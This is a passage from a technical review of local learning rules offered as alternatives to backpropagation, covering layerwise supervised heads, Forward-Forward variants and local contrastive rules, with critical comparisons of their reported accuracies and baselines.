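The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a physical system could settle by itself, in nanoseconds by some estimates. Researchers have built only very small systems of this kind. Scellier and colleagues list a 9-node resistor network, a memristor circuit that classifies Braille words, and an Ising machine (a device that searches for low-energy states) trained on 1,000 MNIST images. *EPIC-CIM* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks for a coherent Ising machine, which uses light for the search. None of these devices runs a predictive coding network, and Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether hardware could efficiently implement the predictive coding energy and its settling.

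## Supervised losses at every layer

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation both try to deliver something close to backpropagation's error to every layer. A simpler approach gives each layer its own small head, here called an auxiliary head, and trains the two together to predict the label. The finished network keeps only the classifier at the top. (Forward-Forward replaces the head with a score, and local self-supervised methods replace the labels.)

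None of these methods is presented as computing backpropagation's gradient, so they have to be judged by their accuracy. Accuracy depends mainly on the size of the heads and on how many separately trained parts the network has.

### One layer at a time

Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, built convolutional networks from the bottom up:

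1. Put a new layer and a new head on top of the frozen layers below.
2. Train both on the labels (for 50 epochs, on CIFAR-10).
3. Freeze the layer, discard the head and go back to step 1.

The method is called greedy because it trains each layer for the best immediate accuracy, regardless of what later layers will need.

They prove that adding a layer need not increase the training loss. The activations from a layer of rectified units are never negative, so a new layer of the same kind can copy them unchanged, and the old head makes the same predictions. The proof assumes that the new layer does not shrink the image and that the optimiser does at least as well as this copy. It does not cover how the resulting loss compares with that of training the whole network at once.

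The smallest head averages the activations within each quarter of the image and applies one linear layer. Larger heads put one or two convolutional layers first. The networks in this table also differ slightly in width and depth.

| Convolutional layers in the head | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (top-1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 58.1% |
| One | 90.4% | 65.7% |
| Two | 91.7% | 69.7% |

Even with the smallest head, accuracy on ImageNet was higher than the 56.5% of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. In the fairest comparison, the 11-layer network VGG-11 with two-convolution heads reached 67.6% on ImageNet, against 67.9% for backpropagation on the same 45-epoch schedule.

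### All the layers at once

Training layers one after another is slow. In a follow-up paper, *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019) trained all the layers together. Each layer computes its activations for a batch, passes them up and updates itself while the layer above processes them. This removes update locking. They also prove that each layer's training converges, provided the outputs of the layer below converge fast enough, but the proof covers only the local loss.

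Parallel training only saves time if the heads need little computation. In a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, a head with two convolutional layers needed twice the computation of the largest layer and gave 92.2% accuracy. A head that shrank the image first needed only 4% of that layer's computation and gave 91.2% accuracy. Belilovsky and colleagues used the second head on ImageNet. It has three 1×1 convolutions and three fully connected layers, so each local update still runs backpropagation through six extra layers.

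On ImageNet, a VGG-13 network with ten separately trained layers reached 64.4% accuracy, against 66.6% for backpropagation. The same network trained as four separate blocks reached 67.8%. ResNet-152 trained as two blocks reached 74.5%, against 74.4% for backpropagation. Every run used a shortened schedule, which is probably why backpropagation scored so far below the 78.3% that the earlier paper lists for ResNet-152. The baselines are matched, but the results don't show how accurate the networks would be with full training.

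In the same year, Nøkland and Eidnes (2019), in *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, gave each layer two heads of one layer each. One predicts the label. The other compares the images in a batch with each other. It computes how similar each pair of images looks in that layer's activations, as a correlation between −1 and 1, and trains the layer to match the similarity of the labels. With ten classes, the target works out at 1 for two images of the same class and −1/9 for two of different classes. The accuracies for an eight-layer VGG-style network were:

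| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94.0% | 73.8% |
| Local, prediction only | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| Local, similarity only | 92.8% | 67.4% |
| Local, both | 94.4% | 75.9% |

The combined loss beats backpropagation on both datasets, but Nøkland and Eidnes chose the architectures and settings to suit that loss and used the same ones for the backpropagation runs. They also ran each experiment only once. Backpropagation's training error was generally as low or lower, so the local losses seem to have helped by reducing overfitting. Nøkland and Eidnes acknowledge that this advantage might disappear on ImageNet, which they lacked the computing power to try.

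Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the method much weaker in different networks when they reimplemented it for *Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks*. On CIFAR-10, it reached 86.5% accuracy with VGG-19, compared with 93.7% for backpropagation, and 75.0% with ResNet-110, compared with 94.6%. Nøkland and Eidnes had already noticed that residual networks did better under their method without shortcut connections.

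Nøkland and Eidnes also tested a version without backpropagation, even inside the heads. It applies the similarity loss directly to statistics of each layer's activations, sends the prediction head's error back through fixed random weights, and gives each layer a random projection of the label instead of the label itself. With this version, the eight-layer network scored 91.0%, 3 points below backpropagation. A network twice as wide reached 92.2%, the best result then reported on CIFAR-10 without backpropagation.

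### Why greedy layers lose information

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, split ResNet-32 into equal blocks and trained each on CIFAR-10 using its own head with one linear layer. Accuracy fell as the number of blocks grew, from 92.6% with one block (ordinary backpropagation) to 89.7% with two, 83.9% with four, 78.8% with eight and 75.4% with 16.

Linear probes showed that the early layers of the greedy networks separated the classes much better than those of the backpropagation network. But after the first block or two, the greedy networks hardly improved, while the backpropagation network kept improving and overtook them.

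Greedy layer-wise training can discard information that later layers need. Suppose a layer can pass on only two of three yes/no features, a, b and c. Features a and b are independent coin flips, and the label is "yes" exactly when they differ. Feature c agrees with the label 80% of the time. A linear head gets 80% accuracy from c but at most 75% from a and b, because no linear rule can compute whether they differ. Greedy training therefore keeps c and drops a or b, which limits later layers to 80%. A later layer could have reached 100% if this layer had kept both a and b.

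Wang and colleagues looked for this loss of information by estimating how much each layer's activations h reveal about the image x, written I(h, x), and about the label y, written I(h, y). They estimated I(h, x) by training a decoder to reconstruct the image, and I(h, y) by training a new convolutional network to classify from h. Under backpropagation, information about the image fell gradually with depth while information about the label stayed constant. In the greedy networks, both dropped within the first few blocks.

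Their remedy, InfoPro, rewards a block for keeping information about the image and penalises it for keeping information that has nothing to do with the label. Nobody can measure that irrelevant part directly, but it is never larger than I(h, x) − I(h, y). Putting this limit in its place, with β as the strength of the penalty, gives the loss

−(1 − β) I(h, x) − β I(h, y).

In practice, each block has two heads, a decoder that reconstructs the image and a classifier that predicts the label, and the block minimises a weighted sum of their errors.

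With ResNet-32 in 16 blocks, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 75.4% to 87.3%. Most of the gain came from replacing the linear head with a larger one, which has a convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. This change alone raised accuracy to 83.8%. Adding the reconstruction decoder raised it to 85.8%, and adding a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, raised it to 87.3%. This was still more than 5 points below backpropagation.

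On ImageNet, InfoPro matched backpropagation with ResNet-101 (78.2% against 78.0%) and ResNet-152 (78.6% against 78.4%), while using about 40% less memory. Both networks were split into only two blocks, so backpropagation still ran through dozens of layers within each block.

### Heads that imitate the rest of the network

In the three-feature example, a head with a hidden layer could work out whether a and b differ, so greedy training would keep both. More generally, the ideal head would be an exact copy of all the layers above, including their weights, because the local gradient would then equal backpropagation's. That head would save nothing over backpropagation, so recent methods try to get some of the benefit with a smaller copy.

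AugLocal, the method of Ma and colleagues, copies the design of the layers above but not their weights. For each layer it picks a few of the later layers, evenly spaced, and builds a head with the same structure and fresh weights. The heads get shallower towards the top of the network, where fewer layers remain. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-110 in 55 separately trained parts, accuracy rose steadily with the maximum depth of the head:

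| Maximum head depth | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.6% |

Here "depth" counts residual blocks, plus one for the final classifier. Each residual block in this network has two convolutional layers, so at depth 6 the gradient for a low layer passes through about a dozen convolutions. The network has 55 of these overlapping stretches of backpropagation. Ma and colleagues estimate that with perfect parallelism, training takes (d + 1)/(L + 1) of the time backpropagation takes, where d is the maximum head depth and L is the number of separately trained parts. With d = 6, this is one eighth for ResNet-110 but about 40% for ResNet-32, which has 16 parts.

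*MAN++* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also copies weights. After each gradient step, it uses a running average to move the head's weights slightly towards those of the first layer or residual unit in the next block. A learned bias and scale correct for differences between the two blocks. No gradient passes between blocks, but the method is not strictly local because it copies weights from one block to another, as weight transport does, though slowly and only between neighbouring blocks.

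The table compares ImageNet results for supervised local methods. "Parts" is the number of separately trained pieces.

| Method | Network | Parts | Local | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled greedy learning | VGG-13 | 10 | 64.4% | 66.6% |
| AugLocal | VGG-13 | 10 | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| MAN++ | VGG-13 | 10 | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| AugLocal | ResNet-101 | 34 | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| MAN++ | ResNet-101 | 4 | 78.3% | 78.0% |
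| MAN++ | ResNet-152 | 2 | 79.2% | 78.4% |

MAN++ has the highest accuracies, and it beats backpropagation when the network has two or four blocks. However, its backpropagation figures for all four convolutional networks match, to two decimals, those that Wang and colleagues or Ma and colleagues had already published. Su and colleagues probably reused them. If so, small differences in training could explain a lead of less than one point.

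The reported 4.7-point gain over decoupled greedy learning on VGG-13 is also too high, because the 64.4% baseline comes from the shortened 2019 training schedule. When Ma and colleagues reran that method with longer training, it reached 67.3%, which would cut the gain to 1.8 points.

Su and colleagues also report small improvements over backpropagation on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. But their backpropagation baseline got worse as the network grew, from 64.4% for the smallest transformer to 60.8% for the largest, so the comparison is with poorly trained networks. MAN++ still falls behind backpropagation when a network is split into many small parts. Its best CIFAR-10 score for ResNet-110 in 55 parts is 91.3%, against 94.6% for backpropagation and 94.0% for AugLocal.

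A recent result with linear heads shows how much larger heads contribute. *LocalProp* (Grigore, Georgescu and Ionescu, 2026) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 14 groups of layers and reached 47.4% accuracy, or 55.8% when each group was first pre-trained on unlabelled images. Its backpropagation reference is 76.1%. This is not a matched baseline, but the local networks had about 1.2 times as many parameters, which if anything should have helped them. In a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the early blocks separated the classes quickly and then levelled off, as Wang and colleagues had found five years earlier. Letting gradients run through four of the transformer's 12 blocks at a time nearly closed the gap, reaching 86.2% against 87.3% for backpropagation.

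### Fixed heads and closed-form solutions

Most of the heads above learn by backpropagation, so even a short one needs an error signal sent back through its own forward weights. Two recent methods avoid this, but both lose accuracy on harder datasets.

The local rule LLS, which Apolinario, Roy and Roy, in *LLS*, presented at the WACV computer vision conference in 2025, replaces the trained head with a fixed matrix B. Each row of B belongs to one class and holds a square wave, a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 at a frequency specific to that class. A layer's score for a class is the sum of its activations multiplied by that row. If p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y marks the correct class, the gradient for layer k is

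(φ′(zₖ) ⊙ Bᵀ(p − y)) hₖ₋₁ᵀ.

This has the same form as direct feedback alignment, except that the error comes from the layer's own prediction instead of the network's output. The feedback does use the same matrix as the prediction, but since B never changes, the two copies cannot drift apart. A variant called LLS-MxM learns how to mix the rows, which lets similar classes share a pattern. With an eight-layer VGG network, averaged over five runs, the accuracies were:

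| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94.1% | 73.7% | 61.1% |
| Trained linear heads | 91.9% | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| LLS-MxM | 90.9% | 68.8% | 51.4% |
| LLS | 88.6% | 58.8% | 36.0% |

The gap between LLS and backpropagation grows from 5 points with ten classes to 25 points with 200 classes. Apolinario and colleagues attribute this to the fixed patterns, which force the network to treat every pair of classes as equally different and which start to overlap when there are many classes.

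LLS takes the idea of periodic patterns from synchronised activity in the brain, but the periodicity does not seem to help larger networks. With the same VGG network on CIFAR-10, fixed random vectors scored 90.5%, better than square waves, though square waves are easier to generate on small devices. The reported saving of about 300 times fewer operations counts only the work of producing the learning signal, and trained linear heads save nearly as much. However, LLS avoids the roughly 100,000 extra parameters those heads need on CIFAR-10.

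Forward Projection, by O'Shea and Rajendran (2025), in *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection*, uses neither heads nor gradients. It gives each layer a target for its values before the activation function:

z̃ₖ = g(Q hₖ₋₁) + g(U y),

where Q and U are fixed random matrices and g is a nonlinear function. Each layer then finds the weights that best predict these targets from its inputs, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. If the columns of H are the layer's inputs for all the training examples, and those of Z̃ the matching targets, the answer is

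Wₖ = Z̃Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where λ sets the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The method goes through the data once and never revisits a layer.

The two-term target addresses the same problem as InfoPro. If the target depended only on the label, it would be the same for all images of a class, and the layer would learn to discard all other information about the input. The term with Q preserves some of that information.

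Forward Projection sends no error backward, not even from a unit's output to its own incoming weights. It is local to each layer but not to each connection, because the matrix inverse combines the correlations between all the layer's inputs over the whole training set, which no single synapse could compute.

On Fashion-MNIST, the method came close to backpropagation in a fully connected network. On CIFAR-10 it underfitted, although it still beat the other local methods in the comparison. Its best results are on medical images with very few training examples. With ten chest X-rays per class, it scored 76.6 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while backpropagation scored 59.7. However, backpropagation scored only 69.0 on the 30 training images, so that network probably did not train properly and is a weak baseline.

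## The Forward-Forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) also gives every layer its own objective, but it uses a single score in place of the auxiliary head that supervised local methods use. Training takes two forward passes and no backward pass. Each layer changes its weights to raise its score on real data in one pass and to lower it on false data in the other. Later versions replaced most of these parts, and many of those versions in effect train a label classifier at every layer.

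### Goodness and the two passes

The label has to be part of the network's input. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes the usual arrangement for MNIST, in which the first ten pixels of the image hold the label. The pixel for the chosen digit is set to 255 and the other nine to 0. An image with its correct label is a positive example, and the same image with a random wrong label is a negative one. The two differ only in the label, so a layer can separate them only by detecting whether the label fits the image.

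The score, called goodness, is the sum of the layer's squared activities, g = Σᵢ hᵢ². Each layer minimises

log(1 + exp(θ − g⁺)) + log(1 + exp(g⁻ − θ)),

where g⁺ is the goodness of a positive example, g⁻ that of a negative one, and θ a threshold. The loss is small when g⁺ is well above the threshold and g⁻ well below it. With rectified units and learning rate η, differentiating it gives the change to the weight from input xⱼ to unit i:

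- for a positive example, +2η σ(θ − g⁺) hᵢxⱼ
- for a negative example, −2η σ(g⁻ − θ) hᵢxⱼ

Here σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The update is Hebbian for real data and anti-Hebbian for false data. The factor σ is shared by the whole layer and is large when the layer misclassifies the example. With θ = 2, a real example with goodness 1 gets a factor of 0.73, and one with goodness 5 gets 0.05. The update at each synapse therefore depends on the activity at its two ends, the layer's total goodness, and a signal for which pass is running. The rule needs no weight transport, and each layer can update as soon as its activities are computed.

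Each layer divides its activities by their length before passing them up. *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the next layer could otherwise separate positive from negative data by the length of its input alone. For example, if a layer with two units produces the activities (3, 4) for the correct label and (0.3, 0.4) for a wrong one, its goodness is 25 and 0.25 respectively, so it separates the two cases. Without normalisation, the next layer could separate them equally well by copying its input, and would learn nothing new. Dividing by the length turns both vectors into (0.6, 0.8), so the next layer has to find other evidence, though none remains in this example because the two vectors differed only in length.

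To classify an image, the network writes each candidate label into the image in turn, runs a forward pass for each, adds up the goodness of the layers and picks the label with the highest total (*On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, 2025). This is slow when there are many classes. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) reports 57 milliseconds per CIFAR-100 image for a Forward-Forward network, compared with 1.3 for a similar network trained by backpropagation.

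### Whether the objective or the locality is to blame

Forward-Forward differs from backpropagation in both its objective and its locality, so either could cause a gap in accuracy. Gong, Li and Abdulla (2025), in *Mono-Forward*, separated the two in a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They first kept the goodness objective but applied it only at the top, and backpropagated its error through the whole network. They then changed the objective in steps.

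| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | 97.35% | 87.88% | 48.59% |
| Goodness objective, global error | 97.97% | 87.64% | 50.05% |
| The same, with every wrong label as a negative | 98.10% | 89.12% | 53.27% |
| The same, without normalisation | 98.13% | 88.23% | 49.52% |
| Backpropagation | 98.69% | 90.42% | 58.41% |

Global error alone added only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. Using every wrong label helped more, and it changes what the loss is. If f⁺ is the goodness of the correct label and fᵢ that of wrong label i, the loss becomes

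log(1 + Σᵢ exp(fᵢ − f⁺)) = −log[exp(f⁺) / (exp(f⁺) + Σᵢ exp(fᵢ))].

The right-hand side is the softmax cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, with goodness as the class score. Since this variant also sends errors through the whole network, it is ordinary backpropagation on an unusual network. Its remaining gap of about 5 points must come from how the network produces its scores. Removing the normalisation made matters worse, so the likelier causes are the label pixels and the squared activities. (Elsewhere in the paper the two variants with global error and normalisation score 53.68% and 54.02% on CIFAR-10, which makes the size of each step uncertain. Backpropagation is still about 5 points ahead of the better one.)

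Gong and colleagues then dropped the label pixels and the second pass. Their Mono-Forward method trains every layer through its own linear head, using essentially the prediction loss of Nøkland and Eidnes. In the fully connected network, it reached 58.30% on CIFAR-10, against 58.94% for backpropagation in the same comparison. In a four-layer convolutional network, it reached 84.97% on CIFAR-10, against 86.22% for backpropagation, and 63.28% on CIFAR-100, against 70.37%.

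### One goodness score per class

Label pixels work poorly in convolutional networks, because each filter covers only a small patch and most patches do not contain the label. *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023) uses labels that extend across the whole image. SymBa changes the loss by dropping the threshold and comparing g⁺ with g⁻ directly. Self-contrastive Forward-Forward builds its pairs without labels.

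Most recent versions build on channel-wise competition, which *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel–Class Assignment* (Ghader, Kheradpisheh and colleagues, 2026) traces to Papachristodoulou and colleagues. This method divides a layer's channels into one group per class. The goodness of a class is the mean squared activity of its group, and the layer trains on the cross-entropy of these scores. Training needs only one forward pass, with no false data and no label in the image. In effect, each layer has a linear head with fixed weights, in which each channel contributes only to its own class's score.

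DeeperForward, by Sun and colleagues, measures goodness by the mean activity instead of the mean square. The gradient of a squared activity is proportional to the activity, so weakly active units barely learn under the mean square. The mean gives every active unit the same gradient, though rectified units that are off still get none. DeeperForward also uses a stricter normalisation that removes this mean. Sun and colleagues trained networks of 17 layers with the method.

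Strict normalisation brings back the problem in the (3, 4) example. Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026), in *HCL-FF*, trained linear probes on the last layer of a DeeperForward network before and after normalisation. Accuracy fell from 84.46% to 76.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.38% to 35.47% on CIFAR-100, because much of the information about the class was in the magnitudes that normalisation removes. Batch normalisation, which some earlier versions used, avoids the drop but passes goodness to deeper layers, which can reuse it without learning anything new.

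HCL-FF adds a contrastive loss like InfoPro's at each layer, applied after normalisation. Lower layers also only have to tell broad groups of classes apart, and the groups become finer towards the top. The groups come from clustering the classes in a network trained beforehand. With both changes, the probes gave 91.93% on CIFAR-10 before normalisation and 91.91% after it. With strong data augmentation throughout, the contrastive loss alone raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 54.65% to 63.77%, the coarse-to-fine labels alone raised it to 61.61%, and both together to 70.76%.

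Hyperspherical Forward-Forward gives every class one or more trained unit-length vectors, called prototypes, at each layer. A class's score is the similarity between its prototypes and the layer's normalised activities, and the loss raises the correct class's score above the others. With one prototype per class, this is again a linear head with unit-length weights and inputs. The convolutional version puts extra convolutions between the layer and its prototypes, so training the layer still requires backpropagation through those convolutions. Removing them lowered a three-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.18% to 73.97%.

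Ghader and colleagues still used channels to score classes, but let training determine how much each channel contributes to each class. Each channel has one weight per class, and a softmax makes its weights add up to 1. Extra penalties encourage each channel to concentrate on a few classes and different classes to use different channels. At test time the network averages the layers' scores, giving more weight to layers that had a lower loss on validation images. A four-layer network with half as many channels as DeeperForward scored 81.85% on CIFAR-10, against DeeperForward's 79.49%.

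### Image results in 2026

The table gives each method's accuracy followed by the backpropagation figure in the same paper.

| Dataset | HCL-FF | Hyperspherical Forward-Forward | Learnable channel–class assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.68% / 93.98% | 83.08% / 84.37% | 89.37% / 94.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.09% / 76.72% | 54.34% / 55.16% | 63.52% / 70.70% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 48.46% / 64.40% | – | 49.87% / 61.8% |
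| ImageNet | – | 25.70% / 71.59% | – |

HCL-FF has the highest scores on both CIFAR datasets, but this "state of the art" covers only Forward-Forward methods. Nøkland and Eidnes's combined loss, which resembles HCL-FF's, had already scored higher on both in 2019, though in a different network. HCL-FF's CIFAR baseline is a widened ResNet-20 with the same number of parameters. Yao and colleagues also point out that HCL-FF beats the standard ResNet-20 (91.25% and 67.20%), but that network is smaller. They report a gain of 17 points over DeeperForward on CIFAR-100, of which about 12 remain without the strong augmentation.

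Hyperspherical Forward-Forward comes within 1.3 points of its baseline on both CIFAR datasets, but that baseline is a small network that scores about 10 points below the ResNets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with VGG16, the gap is 46 points. The paper calls the method one of the first greedy local methods to pass 25% on ImageNet, but this is true only under a narrow definition of such methods, since Belilovsky and colleagues had reached more than twice that accuracy in 2018, even with their smallest heads. The paper's other ImageNet figure, 65.96%, comes from freezing convolutional layers already trained with backpropagation and training only the final layers with the local method.

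Ghader and colleagues' network reached 69.74% on CIFAR-100 with three times as many channels, one point below the backpropagation figure. They took that figure from other papers, so it is not a matched baseline for the wider network. On CIFAR-10 the mismatch favors backpropagation, because they mark its result as using data augmentation and do not mark their own. Reproductions of the older method, DeeperForward, also differ. It scores 35.95% on Tiny ImageNet in Yao and colleagues' comparison and 41.36% in Ghader and colleagues', a 5-point difference that is larger than the one between the two groups' own methods.

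### Moving inputs and an error floor

Adding layers helps these methods less than one would expect. Hyperspherical Forward-Forward scored 83.18% on CIFAR-10 with three convolutional layers and 83.48% with eleven. Channel-wise competition fell from 78.11% with four layers to 75.28% with 14. *The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) offers a theory of why Forward-Forward falls behind backpropagation as networks get deeper and tasks harder.

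They study a residual network of L layers, in which each layer normalises its result and adds 1/L of it to its input. For a single layer with everything below it frozen, they prove that the loss ℒ satisfies

‖∇ℒ‖² ≥ 2μ(ℒ − ℒ*),

where ℒ* is the lowest loss near the starting weights and μ is a positive constant. The gradient can then be small only when the loss is close to ℒ*, so each step of gradient descent removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The proof assumes bounded activities, a smooth goodness function and a threshold that rises on a set schedule. It also assumes that the goodness gradients of different training examples are clearly distinct at the start, which is likely in very wide networks. The result holds only while the weights stay near their starting values, and Wu and colleagues do not show that they do so through a long training run.

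When all layers learn at once, each update to one layer changes the inputs of the layers above it. Under one more assumption, that a layer's loss is not too sensitive to its input, the average gap V after k steps satisfies

Vₖ ≤ (1 − ημ/2)ᵏ V₀ + a constant.

The first term shrinks to zero, and the remaining constant is the error floor. Backpropagation has no such constant, because all its updates lower one shared loss.

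The formula is only an upper bound, so it is consistent with a floor but doesn't prove that one exists, and Wu and colleagues leave this question open. Their evidence comes from a toy problem with two classes of random points and networks of 2 to 16 layers, where the loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps and then slowed near a level that depended on depth. They describe no control run in which the layers trained one at a time. The floor may also be avoidable, because the bottom layer's input never changes, so that layer can converge, after which the next layer's input stops changing too. Belilovsky and colleagues' convergence proof for layers trained in parallel uses the same idea.

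### Collapsing representations and learning capacity

The other half of the theory concerns what the layers represent. Wu and colleagues record, for each layer, how similar its normalised activities are for every pair of inputs. If all the entries in this table equal 1, the layer responds to every input in the same direction and cannot tell them apart. They prove that the distance from this collapsed state shrinks exponentially with depth when three conditions hold:

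- Each layer's weights are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The long-run rate at which layers change the similarities is a contraction.
- The similarities are already close to the collapsed state.

The assumption of independent weights fits a network better before training than after. The theorem is also not specific to Forward-Forward, since an untrained network about to undergo backpropagation would meet the same conditions. The algorithms differ in their error signals. With squared goodness, a layer's error signal for each example is a multiple of its activities for that example, so if all the activities point in one direction, so do all the error signals. Backpropagation sends errors back from the output, and these still differ between two images of different classes that the layer has confused.

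To compare the two, Wu and colleagues measure how many directions a layer's error signals cover. If M is the average of δδᵀ over the examples, where δ is the error signal, the effective rank is

(trace M)² / trace(M²).

It is 4 when the signals spread evenly over four directions and 1 when they all lie along one. The effective learning capacity is the sum over layers of the effective rank minus 1. For Forward-Forward, the excess above 1 shrinks by a constant factor per layer, so the sum stays below a fixed limit at any depth. For backpropagation they prove that the capacity is at least

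L × max(0, e^(−8ρ)r − 1),

where r is the effective rank at the output and ρ limits how much the backward path can stretch or shrink an error, to a factor of at most e^ρ. If the bracket is positive, this grows in proportion to depth.

The proof for backpropagation assumes that the backward path multiplies errors by nearly the same matrix for every input. Wu and colleagues call this a strong assumption that is sufficient but not necessary. They tested it in untrained networks with random inputs, where the largest deviation fell from 1.14 with 4 layers to 0.21 with 64 layers. The bound is also weak with few classes. For ten classes, the output errors span at most nine directions, so the bound exceeds zero only if ρ is below about 0.27, meaning the whole backward path stretches errors by less than about a third.

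The fixed limit for Forward-Forward also has a problem, because it requires a contraction per layer that does not weaken as networks get deeper. When each layer adds only 1/L of its result, each layer of a deeper network changes the representation less, so the contraction should weaken in proportion. The sum could then grow with depth for Forward-Forward as well. The theorem is stated for the residual network, but the paper's appendix describes it as a result for fully connected networks and leaves the residual case to later work. The theory is best read as a plausible mechanism, and the experiments provide stronger support.

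### Two interventions on CIFAR-10

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer convolutional network blockwise with the goodness loss, varying the block size but keeping the network, label pixels and 200-epoch schedule the same. Each accuracy is the best test score averaged over three runs.

| Blocks × layers per block | Accuracy | Mean effective rank of error signals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 53.02% | 2.2 |
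| 6 × 2 | 58.09% | 5.1 |
| 4 × 3 | 67.57% | 4.9 |
| 3 × 4 | 72.22% | 5.1 |
| 2 × 6 | 76.21% | 7.6 |
| 1 × 12 | 78.74% | 8.0 |
| Backpropagation with cross-entropy | 85.67% | 31.7 |

Relaxing locality recovered 25.7 of the 32.7 points that separate strictly local training from backpropagation. The other 7 points remain even when one goodness signal trains the whole network, so they reflect the objective and other differences between the two setups. Gong and colleagues instead attributed most of the gap to the objective, but their network had only two hidden layers, and locality probably hurts performance more as depth increases. Wu and colleagues caution that larger blocks also mean fewer goodness heads and fewer separate optimisers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of how far errors travel.

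The effective rank explains less than the theory suggests. Accuracy rose by 14 points when blocks grew from two layers to four, while the effective rank stayed at about 5.

The other experiment changed the weight updates directly. Any update matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and Forward-Forward's updates tend to concentrate on a few strong patterns. Wu and colleagues evened out the strengths while keeping the overall size of the update. Strengths of 7 and 1, for example, would both become 5. In a three-layer network, fully evening out the strengths raised Forward-Forward's accuracy from 47.40% to 57.74% and backpropagation's from 77.56% to 78.97%. Narrow updates therefore account for part of the gap between the two methods, but 21 points remained.

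Training settings can matter as much as either intervention. In a separate test in the same paper, a three-layer network with the same channel widths scored 73.73% on CIFAR-10 with Forward-Forward and 76.03% with backpropagation. That Forward-Forward run lasted 50 epochs, used a threshold that changed during training and limited the size of the gradients. Wu and colleagues do not explain why it scored about 26 points higher than their other three-layer runs.

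## Local self-supervised learning: the proof of equality in linear networks

Forward-Forward normally needs labels to make its false data. Local self-supervised rules also give every layer its own score, but they make their examples from unlabelled images. For years, no theory connected what each layer optimises under such a rule to what backpropagation would do with the same loss at the top of the network. *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?* (Zihan, Delrocq and colleagues, 2026) provides one, and proves that the local rule and backpropagation give exactly the same update in a network of linear layers with special weights.

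### Contrastive learning, layer by layer

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise which pieces of data belong together. Two altered copies of one image, such as different crops, form a positive pair, and copies of two different images form a negative pair. Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2020), in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*, describe a well-known version called contrastive predictive coding. (Despite the name, its activities do not settle as they do in predictive coding.) A reference vector c holds the network's activities for one piece of data. A trained matrix B turns c into a prediction, and the score u = hᵀBc measures how well the prediction fits the activities h for another piece. The network has to pick out the true partner from among several impostors, and its loss is

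−log[exp(u⁺) / (exp(u⁺) + Σᵢ exp(uᵢ))],

where u⁺ is the score of the true partner and uᵢ the score of impostor i. Backpropagation then trains the whole network on this loss.

Illing and colleagues turned this into a local rule, CLAPP (contrastive, local and predictive plasticity). Each layer has its own matrix B and its own loss, and no gradient passes between layers. Each step uses one pair at a time. The loss is max(0, 1 − u) for a positive pair and max(0, 1 + u) for a negative one. The weight from unit j to unit i of the next layer changes by

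γ × (Bc)ᵢ × φ′(zᵢ) × hⱼ.

The same signal γ is broadcast to every unit in a layer. It is zero when the score already clears the margin of 1, and otherwise positive for a positive pair and negative for a negative pair. The prediction (Bc)ᵢ arrives through sideways connections from units in the same layer, and those connections learn by a Hebbian rule with the same γ. Updating a synapse therefore requires the activity at its two ends, γ, the sideways prediction, and a short memory of c.

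Blocking the gradient between layers reduced accuracy on STL-10 by about 5 percentage points, while none of the other simplifications reduced it by much more than one point. Zihan and colleagues wanted to explain and reduce this gap.

### One form for four rules

They write the loss of every rule they study in terms of the score hᵀBc and a decreasing function f. A decreasing f means that a higher score for the positive sample, or a lower one for the negative, reduces the loss. The loss takes one of two forms:

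- **Two-term form:** f(h⁺ᵀBc⁺) + f(−h⁻ᵀBc⁻)
- **Difference form:** f((h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀBc)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are a layer's activities for the positive and negative samples, and c⁺ and c⁻ are their references. The four rules differ in how they choose the references, B, and f.

| Rule | Reference | B | f(x) | Form | Normalises activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | The sample's own activities | Identity | −x | Two-term | Yes |
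| SCFF | The sample's own activities | Identity | −log σ(x − θ) | Two-term | Yes |
| PhyLL | A fixed random vector for each layer | Identity | log(1 + e⁻ˣ) | Difference | Yes |
| CLAPP | Activities for another copy of the positive image | Trained | max(0, 1 − x) | Two-term | No |

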